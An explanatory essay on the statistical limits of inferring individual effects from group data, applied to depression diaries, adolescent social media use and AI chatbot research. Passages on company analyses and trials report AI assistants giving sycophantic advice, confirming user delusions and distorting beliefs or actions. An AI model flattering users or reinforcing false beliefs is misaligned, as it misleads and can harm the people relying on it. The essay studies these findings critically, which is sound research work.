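Chance therefore explains very little of the spread. If the true correlations between depressed mood and loss of pleasure follow a bell curve, about 95% of people have a correlation between 0 and 0.8. The two symptoms rise and fall together closely in some people and barely at all in others. Individual correlations between depressed mood and worry also ranged widely, from −0.11 to 0.89.

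Different mental processes are not necessarily at work in these people. When a healthy participant reports almost no depressed mood all month, the ratings vary so little that small errors in moving the slider can hide a real link. Similarly, a diary could not show how a student's reasoning varies with her use of an assistant if she uses it for exactly an hour every day.

Fisher and colleagues believe such differences could matter for treatment. Therapists treat phobias by having patients face what they avoid, assuming that less avoidance will reduce fear over time. Fear and avoidance were unrelated in some participants, and the researchers call for studies of whether these people respond to the treatment at all. The correlations can't answer this, because a month of data on how fear and avoidance vary together does not show what would happen if a therapist changed one of them.

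The evidence therefore supports the paper's general claim better than its largest numbers do. Adolf and Fried objected to the paper's strict view of when generalisation is possible, but they cite it for the conclusion that full ergodicity is the exception in psychological data.

### An index of ergodicity

Fisher and colleagues compared two variables at a time, which becomes unwieldy with a long questionnaire. In *Toward a Psychology of Individuals*, Golino, Nesselroade and Christensen (2025) propose the *Ergodicity Information Index*, a single number for a whole set of variables. It estimates how much information researchers lose when they use one population-wide structure to describe everyone.

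The calculation starts from repeated measurements of several variables in each person. The software turns each person's data into a network, in which a line joins two variables that vary together, and builds another network for the population. To combine the individual networks while recording who has which line, it can give each person a different prime number. If three people receive 2, 3 and 5, a line found only in the first and third people's networks gets the weight 2 × 5 = 10. Every whole number above 1 has a single set of prime factors, so the 10 shows exactly whose networks contain the line.

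The next step is to estimate the *algorithmic complexity* of the combined network and of the population network, which are the two values used to calculate the index. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce an object. A short program is enough when everyone has the same network, but it has to be longer when everyone's network is different. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so the software approximates it. *Ergodicity Information Index*, the documentation by Golino and Christensen, gives the default as 5,000 shuffles of the data.

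Golino and colleagues tested the index on simulated data, where it distinguished ergodic from non-ergodic systems. They then applied it to two real datasets, one from personality research and one from neuroscience, and found that both were non-ergodic. They also found groups of people in each dataset, and the members of some groups were similar enough for one network to describe them all. Hamaker and Schuurman interpret these results, together with Fisher's, as showing that some people are alike in some ways some of the time, but that individuals tend to differ at least to some extent.

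Finding groups of similar people, the intermediate possibility, could be useful in research on assistants. Students who ask for hints might share one pattern and students who ask for finished answers another. Lena would then need to know only which group she belongs to. But the index compares patterns of connection, so two students with the same pattern would look alike even if one scored 30 points higher throughout. A shared pattern also would not show whether the assistant affected either student.

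### Counting the people who show an effect

Few psychologists make checks of this kind. Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, found that the ergodic fallacy was common in all three fields they searched and most common in cognitive psychology. They had predicted this because cognitive psychology makes claims about mechanisms that every mind is supposed to share. Clinical and educational psychologists more often study whether a treatment or teaching method works.

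McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, suggest that researchers report how many participants show the claimed effect. Their opening example is a 1906 livestock exhibition where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton found that the average guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight. The guesses ranged from below 1,000 pounds to above 1,400, and only one visitor had guessed 1,197, so "people judged the weight perfectly" describes the crowd's average but almost none of the individual visitors.

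McManus and colleagues showed 588 members of the public and 244 researchers the results of a psychology experiment, followed by a typical conclusion beginning "People judged ...", and asked what percentage of the participants "people" was meant to cover. Most respondents in both groups thought it meant a majority. Most also thought that a majority *should* respond as described if the result is to support a general theory of how minds work. Yet McManus and colleagues found published claims that fitted only a minority of the participants, sometimes a tiny one.

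A claim that combines several effects is especially likely to fail for individuals even when group results support it. If 60% of participants show one effect and 60% show another, as few as 20% may show both. If 60% show a third effect, there may be no participant who shows all three. McManus and colleagues simulated data in which the group results supported such a combined claim, although no simulated participant fitted it.

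Counting how many people show an effect requires an experiment in which each participant completes both conditions. Comparing separate groups can give absurd results even about averages. In a 1999 experiment by Michael Birnbaum, some people rated how large the number 9 is and others rated 221, and 9 received the higher average rating. People presumably compared 9 with other small numbers and 221 with other three-digit numbers. Nobody who saw both would have rated 9 as larger. McManus and colleagues accept that separate groups are sometimes the better choice, for example in many studies of interventions. Studies of sessions with an AI assistant may be such a case, because a student can't unlearn what she learned in the first condition before she starts the second.

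Counting how many people improve or worsen can mislead, because individual scores also vary by chance. Suppose an assistant lowers every student's score by exactly 2 points, and each student takes one test with it and one without. If chance makes the difference between the two tests vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 58% of the students will score lower with the assistant and 42% will score higher. Someone relying on the count could conclude that the assistant helps 42% of students, although it harms all of them equally. McManus and colleagues ran four experiments to rule out several explanations of this sort for their own findings. They also recommend methods that estimate how common an effect is in the population, including a test of whether more than half of people have it.

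### Social media and adolescents

The closest precedent for research on AI users is a series of studies of adolescents and social media led by Patti Valkenburg and Ine Beyens at the University of Amsterdam. Earlier research had mostly found weak and inconsistent average associations between social media use and well-being. These averages could hide positive associations in some adolescents and negative ones in others.

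In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Valkenburg and colleagues asked 63 adolescents six times a day for a week about their recent social media use and how they felt. Across the 2,155 completed reports, 46% of the adolescents tended to feel better after passive use, such as looking at other people's posts, while 10% felt worse and 44% felt neither better nor worse.

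*Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem*, a larger study from 2021, collected 34,930 reports from 387 adolescents aged 13 to 15, who were prompted six times a day for three weeks. Valkenburg and colleagues measured the effect of social media use on each adolescent's self-esteem with a standardised coefficient, which is on roughly the same scale as a correlation. They treated anything between −0.10 and +0.10 as no effect or a very small one. Of the adolescents, 88% fell within that range, 4% showed a positive effect and 8% a negative one.

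The two sets of percentages are hard to compare because one study measured momentary mood and the other self-esteem. Both studies also use the word "effect", which their designs cannot establish, because the researchers observed when adolescents used social media and did not assign it. A boring afternoon, for example, could have led to both scrolling and low mood.

Sampling error is also a problem. The 2021 study has about 90 reports per adolescent, which gives each person's coefficient a standard error of roughly 0.105, slightly more than the cut-off of 0.10. Suppose the true coefficients average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then only about 5% of adolescents have a true coefficient beyond ±0.10. But if a researcher estimates each person's coefficient separately, the estimates have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.105²), or 0.116, and about 39% of them fall beyond the cut-off.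 The researcher would label most of those adolescents as helped or harmed only because of sampling error. The problem would be worse with about 34 reports each, as in the 2020 study.

The Amsterdam researchers used partial pooling, a statistical method that draws noisy individual estimates towards the group's average. This guards against the inflation but can cause the opposite error. In the same example, the pooled estimates would have a standard deviation of only about 0.02, and practically none would pass the cut-off, although 5% of adolescents are truly beyond it. The 12% in the 2021 study could therefore be too low.

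In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, Niklas Johannes and colleagues criticise counting individual estimates. They recommend first testing whether the associations vary at all, then using their estimated distribution in the population to work out what share of them is large enough to matter. In the example, this would give the correct 5% if the researcher had estimated the 0.05 accurately, but it would not identify which adolescents make up that 5%. For a particular adolescent with 90 reports and a separately estimated coefficient of −0.15, the 95% interval would still run from about −0.36 to +0.06.

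## Surveys, usage statistics and model tests

Valkenburg and colleagues had about 90 reports from each adolescent, which was still too few to say much about any one of them. Studies of AI assistants usually have far less data per user. A cross-sectional survey collects one set of answers from each person. Companies' usage statistics cover millions of people but often count messages or conversations without following anyone over time. The standard tests of AI models involve no users.

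### Surveys of AI users

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports a survey of 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media. The questionnaire covered how often they used AI tools, how much they practised *cognitive offloading* (leaving tasks such as remembering to a device), and how critically they thought. Some critical thinking questions came from an established test, while others asked people to rate themselves. Heavier AI users had lower critical thinking scores, and offloading statistically accounted for about 60% of the association.

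The strength of the association is unclear because one of the paper's tables gives a correlation of −0.49 and another gives −0.68. In Gerlich's regression, AI use and several other variables together explain 24% of the variance in critical thinking. A correlation of −0.68 would mean that AI use alone explains 46%, and adding variables cannot lower that share. If all the analyses use the same scores, −0.49 is more credible because it corresponds to 24%.

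In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), which replaced a table that had duplicated another. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected. But the corrected table, on "deep thinking activities", still has the same education figures as the table on critical thinking scores, so its numbers need to be treated with caution.

Even if all its figures were correct, the survey could not show that AI use weakens anyone's thinking. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skills, that the survey's design does not establish causality. Age is one alternative explanation, because the youngest participants used AI most and scored lowest on critical thinking. If age had a correlation of −0.7 with AI use and +0.7 with critical thinking, AI use and critical thinking would have a correlation of −0.49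 even if they were unrelated among people of the same age. Gerlich's regression table includes education but not age.

Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants. One described feeling less need to solve problems alone and said, "It's like I'm losing my ability to think critically." This is a report of change within one person, but there is no earlier test score to compare it with.

Very different histories could lead to the same survey result. Suppose that heavy users average 50 points on a critical thinking test and light users average 60, and that AI has had no effect on the light users. Any of these histories would fit:

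| What happened | Heavy users' average before AI | Average effect of AI on heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Every heavy user lost 10 points | 60 | −10 |
| A quarter of heavy users lost 40 points each and the rest lost nothing | 60 | −10 |
| Weaker reasoners chose to use AI more, and it changed nobody | 50 | 0 |
| Younger people used AI more and also scored lower, and AI changed nobody | 50 | 0 |
| Weaker reasoners chose to use AI more, and each gained 5 points | 45 | +5 |
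| Some people had a stressful week, so they used AI more and did worse on the test | 60 | 0 |

A heavy user who stopped using AI might recover 10 points, lose 5 or notice no difference. Panel surveys can supply some of the missing earlier scores.

A weak association is just as hard to interpret. *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more, and measured their loneliness with a standard eight-question scale. Its statistical model explained about half the variance in loneliness, using factors such as neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic chatbot use. How often people used the chatbot had no significant correlation with loneliness, and the model showed no direct link between use and loneliness. But the same result could appear if chatbots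 made some users much lonelier and others much less lonely.

Liu and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort survey participants into seven profiles and concluded that chatbots can improve or harm well-being, depending on the user. The profiles help describe who uses these products, but they come from answers given at one time. Someone in a lonely, heavily dependent group may have been even lonelier before using a chatbot. The survey also left out anyone who had already quit, whether because the chatbot made them feel worse or because they no longer needed it.

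### Rates published by AI companies

Companies can study their own records, which cover far more people than these surveys. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health emergency or of unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new safety measures but does not update these estimates.

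Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, their term for the potential of a conversation to lead someone to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. An AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives the severe rates as 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

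A more recent analysis, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), looks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise). It draws on a million conversations from March and April 2026, about 38,000 of which were from different users seeking personal guidance.

| Source | What the company counted | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | 0.07% |
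| The same | The same signs | Messages | 0.01% |
| The same | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Users active in a given week | 0.15% |
| The same | The same signs | Messages | 0.03% |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% |
| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | Sycophancy when giving personal guidance | Conversations, one per user | 9% |

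The rates are not comparable, partly because their units differ. A user who sends a hundred messages in a week, one of them worrying, counts as one flagged user in the weekly rate but adds only one flagged message to the message rate. For psychosis or mania, the rates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages imply that the average flagged user has about one-seventh as many flagged messages as the average user has messages of any kind. If people average 50 messages a week, that is about seven flagged messages per flagged user. The signs therefore seem to recur within the week, though the rounded figures allow only a rough estimate.

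Counting conversations gives more weight to people who use an assistant often. Anthropic avoided this in the guidance study by filtering its million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. But the filter also removed the repeat conversations that could have shown whether the same people keep receiving sycophantic answers.

### From one week to a year

A weekly rate does not reveal how many people experience a problem over a longer period. Suppose that a company flags 0.1% of its users each week and that everyone stays active all year. If it flags the same people every week, the total over 52 weeks is 0.1% of users. If each user instead has a fresh 0.1% chance every week, regardless of what happened before, the share flagged at least once is

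1 − 0.999^52 = 0.051, or about 5.1%

The yearly totals differ by a factor of about 50, but the company would publish the same 0.1% every week in both cases.

If one user in a thousand is flagged each week, an individual's risk depends on whether the same users are flagged every time. If they are, those users are flagged in all 52 weeks of the year and everyone else in none. If each week's flagged users are instead an independent random draw, everyone has the same risk, and only about 0.13% of users are flagged in more than one week of the year. Hamaker and Hoekstra make the same point about panic attacks, which a few teenagers may have often and most may never have.

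The most useful figure to add would be the number of different users flagged at least once in the year. Failing that, a company could publish the share of one week's flagged users whom it flags again the next week. This share would be 100% if the same people were flagged every week and 0.1% if each week's flagged users were an independent draw from all users. If it were 75%, another 0.025% of users would enter the flagged group each week, and the yearly total would be at most about 1.4%. The total would be lower if some of those entering had been flagged earlier in the year.

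Unless OpenAI corrects for false alarms, they could greatly inflate even a yearly count of the different users who show signs of psychosis. The company compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.05% of users truly show signs each week, always the same people, and that the company's system detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags a random 0.05% of everyone else. The system would then flag about 0.095% of users each week, just over half of them wrongly. Over a year, it would wrongly flag about 2.6% of users, roughly 50 times as many as truly show signs.

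For rates per conversation, the range of possible yearly totals is even wider. Among users who each have 300 conversations a year, about 21% would encounter severe potential to distort beliefs at least once if it occurred at random in 1 in 1,300 conversations. The share would be only 0.08% if it occurred in every conversation of a few users and never in anyone else's. According to Anthropic, the patterns most often involve people who actively and repeatedly seek guidance on emotionally charged decisions, which suggests that the cases are concentrated among fewer people than a random spread would imply. But Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their data cannot show how concentrated the cases are. Measuring that would require following individual users across their conversations.

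### Rates without a comparison

None of these rates measures an effect of AI. Some people would develop psychosis or mania even if chatbots did not exist, and some of them use ChatGPT. The 0.07% could include people the chatbot harmed, people it helped and people it did not affect.

*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) argues that data from AI platforms are a poor basis for studying health effects because they leave out everyone who does not use the product. It compares this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Adding non-users would help estimate an average effect, although users and non-users differ in many other ways.

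Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring individual harm when they look for signs that a user acted on a distorted belief or regretted following Claude's advice. Some users wrote that a message Claude had drafted for them "wasn't me". The researchers found signs of acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because users who regret something may never return to the conversation to say so. These cases are stronger evidence than the ratings of potential that AI sometimes contributes to harm, but a transcript does not show what the user would have done without Claude. Anthropic likewise says of its guidance study that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

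### What large counts are good for

Company records are so large that they can reveal problems a survey would miss. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a random sample of 666 has about a 63% chance of including none of them. In 1.5 million conversations, a rate of 0.076% corresponds to more than 1,100 cases, and chance alone would change the estimate by only about 6% in either direction.

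Classification errors can matter much more than chance. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the AI model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's. That figure includes any "moderate" conversations that the model rated "severe." According to Anthropic, moderate potential to distort beliefs occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, roughly five times as often as severe potential. If the model wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the published severe rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

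The records also help locate problems. In the same study, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the later guidance study, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of the conversations about relationships. It used these findings to create new training data, and its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's sycophancy rate in tests of relationship guidance. Anthropic cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new data, because it also made other changes. But a developer can find and reduce a common fault in this way without knowing how it affects any particular user.

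A company can also track a problem over time if it keeps measuring it the same way. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones, because it is still refining its definitions and methods. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, but they could not determine why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving feedback, which could raise the rate even if no individual changed.

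Statistics on heavier use can have the same problem. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to report that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks over time. Suppose that half of a chatbot's users send 2 messages a day and the other half send 10, for an average of 6. If all the light users leave, the average among active users rises to 10, even though nobody sends more messages. Tracking a fixed group of people, including those who stop, would avoid this error.

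### Testing a model without its memory

Developers also evaluate models by giving them set questions. In an OpenAI test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company intended in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to cause failures, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary chats. Such a test can show that one model handles the same cases better than another, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will respond to a particular user.

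One reason is that many standard tests are *offline evaluations*, in which a researcher sends each question separately to a model that has no memory of earlier conversations. But assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can draw on stored information about a user. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared the two situations. The researchers had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. Nine were requests for recommendations, such as restaurants or films, and four came from standard tests of knowledge and ethics. The researchers also sent the same prompts repeatedly to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without user history.

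Answers to all nine recommendation prompts varied more in users' accounts than offline. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time offline but 35% in users' accounts, and Patagonia 91% of the time offline but 37% in users' accounts. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, the models gave all four answers in users' accounts, including some they never gave offline. Wang and colleagues had chosen test questions on which the models were already inconsistent, so most questions would probably show less variation.

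Running a full test in hundreds of accounts would have been expensive, so Wang and colleagues simulated ten users by adding past conversations or a personal profile to 514 questions from a knowledge test. The same model's score then varied by several percentage points, about as much as the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with past conversations added gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten offline attempts. Simulated users are only a rough substitute for real ones, since the added profiles tended to produce even more variation on the recommendation prompts than the real accounts did.

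Personalisation may not explain the whole difference between 93% and 35%. A chat app may also give the model standing instructions that a researcher's direct request lacks. The 35% is also ambiguous, much like a weekly rate, because about a third of users might get Tesla every time they asked, or each user might get it about a third of the time. To find out, researchers would need to have the same users ask the same question repeatedly, in a new conversation each time.

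Memory can matter for safety as well as for recommendations. According to OpenAI, a request that looks harmless by itself may be worrying in light of an earlier conversation, so ChatGPT keeps short, temporary notes about serious risks and uses them in later chats. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the new safety measures improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. A test that starts every conversation from scratch would miss both these risks and the effect of the notes.

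## Randomised experiments on groups of users

People in surveys and company records choose when to use an assistant, which makes it hard to separate its effects from their reasons for using it. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use the assistant or not. They can then measure its average effect, but very different individual effects can produce the same average.

### What random assignment reveals

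The table shows what each of four imaginary students would score on an unaided test after a month with an assistant and after a month without it.

| Student | With the assistant | Without it | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 72 | 62 | +10 |
| Ben | 58 | 66 | −8 |
| Cleo | 81 | 75 | +6 |
| Dev | 49 | 45 | +4 |
| Average | 65 | 62 | +3 |

A researcher can see only one of the two scores in each row. If two students chosen at random get the assistant, the researcher can compare their average score with that of the other two. With so few students, the difference may be far from the true average effect. If Ana and Cleo are chosen, for example, it is 76.5 − 55.5, or 21 points. But there are six ways to choose two students out of four, and the average difference across all six is exactly 3 points, which is the true average effect. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. In a large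 trial, the result will usually be close to the true average effect.

Even a very large trial shows only the two columns of scores, not which scores belong to the same student. If the best score with the assistant belonged to the student with the worst score without it, and so on down the list, the individual effects would be +36, +10, −8 and −26, and their average would still be +3. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) states the general rule that even a randomised experiment cannot identify the distribution of individual effects, because each participant reveals at most one of the two outcomes.

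### How many users could be harmed

The two columns do put limits on the individual effects. The simplest case is a test that students either pass or fail. In an imaginary trial, 60% pass after using AI and 50% pass without it. Here a student is "harmed" if she would pass without AI but fail after using it. The same pass rates are compatible with both of these populations:

| Type of student | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
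|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 50% | 10% |
| Passes only after using AI | 10% | 50% |
| Passes only without AI | 0% | 40% |
| Fails either way | 40% | 0% |

*Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) gives the general formula. If *p₁* is the pass rate with AI and *p₀* the pass rate without it, the share harmed is at least *p₀* − *p₁* (or zero if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p₀* and 1 − *p₁*. In the example the upper limit is 40%, because only the 40% of students who fail after using AI can count as harmed. The share harmed would reach that limit only if all of those students would have passed without AI, which is hard to believe, but the trial's results don't rule it out.

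Test scores with a wide range lead to the same problem. In another imaginary trial, the students who used AI average 63 points with a standard deviation of 12, and the others average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the individual effects is then

12² + 10² − 2 × r × 12 × 10 = 244 − 240r

where *r* is the correlation between the scores students would get with AI and the scores they would get without it. Since nobody has both scores, the trial cannot measure *r*. If the individual effects follow a bell curve around the mean gain of 3 points, the share of students harmed depends heavily on it:

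| Correlation *r* | Standard deviation of individual effects | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 39% |
| 0 | 15.6 | 42% |
| −1 | 22.0 | 45% |

A strongly negative correlation is unlikely, because good students tend to do well either way. But even a correlation between 0.5 and 1 leaves a range from 7% to 39%.

The bell curve is also an assumption. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives the best possible limits without it. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves but the individual effects need not, between about 0.5% and 87% of students could be harmed. These limits come from comparing the shares of students below a particular score with and without AI. About 76% would score below 67 without AI, but only 63% after using it. At least 13% must therefore have moved up past 67, so no more than 87% can have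 lost points. Similarly, 2.3% would score below 40 without AI and 2.8% after using it, so at least 0.5% must have dropped below 40. For 87% to be harmed, a large majority would have to lose a little while a small minority gained a lot.

Comparing the two groups' standard deviations gives some information about how much the effects vary. If AI changed every score by the same amount, both groups would have the same standard deviation, so standard deviations of 12 and 10 in a large trial would show that people respond differently. Equal standard deviations would not show that people respond alike, because if both were 10, the individual effects could all be identical or could have a standard deviation of 20.

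### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

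In the March 2025 version, voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. That version also reports that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness and tended to reduce dependence. The abstract of a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, although the analysis found slightly lower dependence after personal conversations, a borderline result (p = 0.05).

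The later summary is safer to rely on. The experiment compared two modes with text and two conversation types with open-ended conversation on four outcomes, making 16 comparisons. If no condition had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The claim about heavy users has another weakness, because the experiment randomised who got a voice chatbot but not who used it heavily, and people who talk to a chatbot for an hour a day may differ from those who type for an hour a day.

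The conditions may have made a difference even though the trial found no significant effects. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a small average effect. It could also have missed large effects on individuals that cancelled out in the average.

Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of their experimental condition. Participants chose how long to chat beyond the five minutes, so this doesn't show that each additional minute did additional harm. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that more use is necessarily harmful.

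Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not fully solve this problem. Suppose all participants begin with a loneliness score of 40. In the second week, half of them go through a break-up, which raises their loneliness by 10 points and leads them to chat for an extra 20 minutes a day. The extra chatting lowers their loneliness by 2 points. The heavy users end at 48 and the light users at 40, so heavy use is associated with 8 more points of loneliness, even though everyone started at the same level and the chatbot helped every heavy user. To measure the effect of chatting longer, researchers would have to assign the number of minutes at random.

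The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare different kinds of ChatGPT use but can't compare using ChatGPT with not using it. Fang and colleagues found that participants were on average less lonely after the four weeks, but they might have become less lonely anyway. A later analysis of these participants, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), found that over the month people's preferences shifted towards talking to AI and away from talking to humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Here too, it is hard to know how much of the shift would have happened without the daily conversations.

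*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant average effect on social health or relationships, although with so few people the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked people how much their daily task had helped or harmed their social lives, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. One version of the score counted only the distance from 4, which prevents benefits and harms from cancelling out. If half the participants answered 2 and half answered 6, their average answer would be a neutral 4, but their average distance from 4 would be 2. The score still depends on people's own judgement of how the chatbot affected them, and nobody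 can observe what their month would have been like without it.

### Advice, personalisation and learning

In 2026, several trials followed people over more than one session. The longest of the three described here covered three weeks of personal advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different version of GPT-4o, which affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged the user. The fourth group had no AI task. The AI groups had 12 conversations about situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

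People given the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They were also more inclined to seek advice from the AI, relative to close friends and family, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others or in intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong.

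The trial does not establish Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy can have lasting effects "even on the median user". A fall of 0.19 points for everybody would produce the observed difference. So would a fall of 1.9 points for one participant in ten and no change for the rest, which would leave the median user unaffected.

Dropout can also bias a randomised trial, because the people who remain in each group may no longer be similar. In the AI groups, 15.7% did not complete all 12 sessions, while in the group without AI, 10% did not complete both surveys. The paper reports no significant difference in dropout (p = 0.36), but its test statistic matches a comparison of the three AI groups only. Dropout is therefore less of a concern for the main results, which compare the sycophantic AI group with the neutral one, than for any comparison with the group that had no AI.

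The finding people quote from a randomised trial need not come from the randomised comparison, as the personalisation trial by Akbulut and colleagues shows. The trial randomly chose which participants got a personalised model for their five daily conversations about relationships, and personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information. The trial also found that people's sense of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly through repeated exposure. But no group had fewer sessions, so this finding rests on comparing earlier days with later ones, as in any study without a control group. Growing familiarity is the obvious explanation, but repeatedly answering the same questions may also have contributed.

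Learning is closer to Lena's concern. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in some rooms and forbade it in others. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. In a second session a week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%, and their unaided essays were better by 0.24 standard deviations.

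These figures describe the effect of being allowed to use AI, and only about 70% of the students allowed to use it did. If permission made no difference to the rest, the average gain among actual users was about 10 points (7.2 / 0.7) on the first test and 5.6 points on the second. The estimates are imprecise. A simple comparison of two groups of this size has a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations, which is larger than the gain of 0.21 after a week. A single student's result would be even coarser, because the first test had only five questions and the average gain of 7.2 points is about a third of one question.

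Contractor and Reyes also compared ways of using AI. The gains lasted among students who used it as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. This is plausible, since students may learn less when they hand over the work. But students chose how to use AI, and those who delegated their essays may have been less interested in the topic to begin with. Only 9% of the AI users delegated their essays, which is about seven students if the two groups were of similar size.

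The positive average contrasts with the results in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, where people did worse on their own after working with AI. Contractor and Reyes mention two more experiments from 2026. In one, software developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI scored substantially worse on an unaided test. In the other, an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. These averages can all be correct, because the tasks, tools and people differ. Contractor and Reyes also deliberately fixed the time available for studying, so their experiment doesn't measure the learning Lena may lose if she uses an assistant to finish her homework sooner and then stops working.

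Students who had access to AI guessed, on average, that it had changed their scores by about as much as the experiment found. But individual students may have guessed too high or too low, so these estimates do not establish how AI affected each student.

### Separating real differences from chance

Researchers can learn more about how effects differ between people by grouping participants by something recorded before random assignment. Shi and colleagues did this in two experiments on emotional support. People first chose whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After five-minute conversations, people rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI beforehand, a pattern that an overall average would have hidden. Random assignment makes the comparison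 within each group sound, but the experiments do not show why the two groups responded differently.

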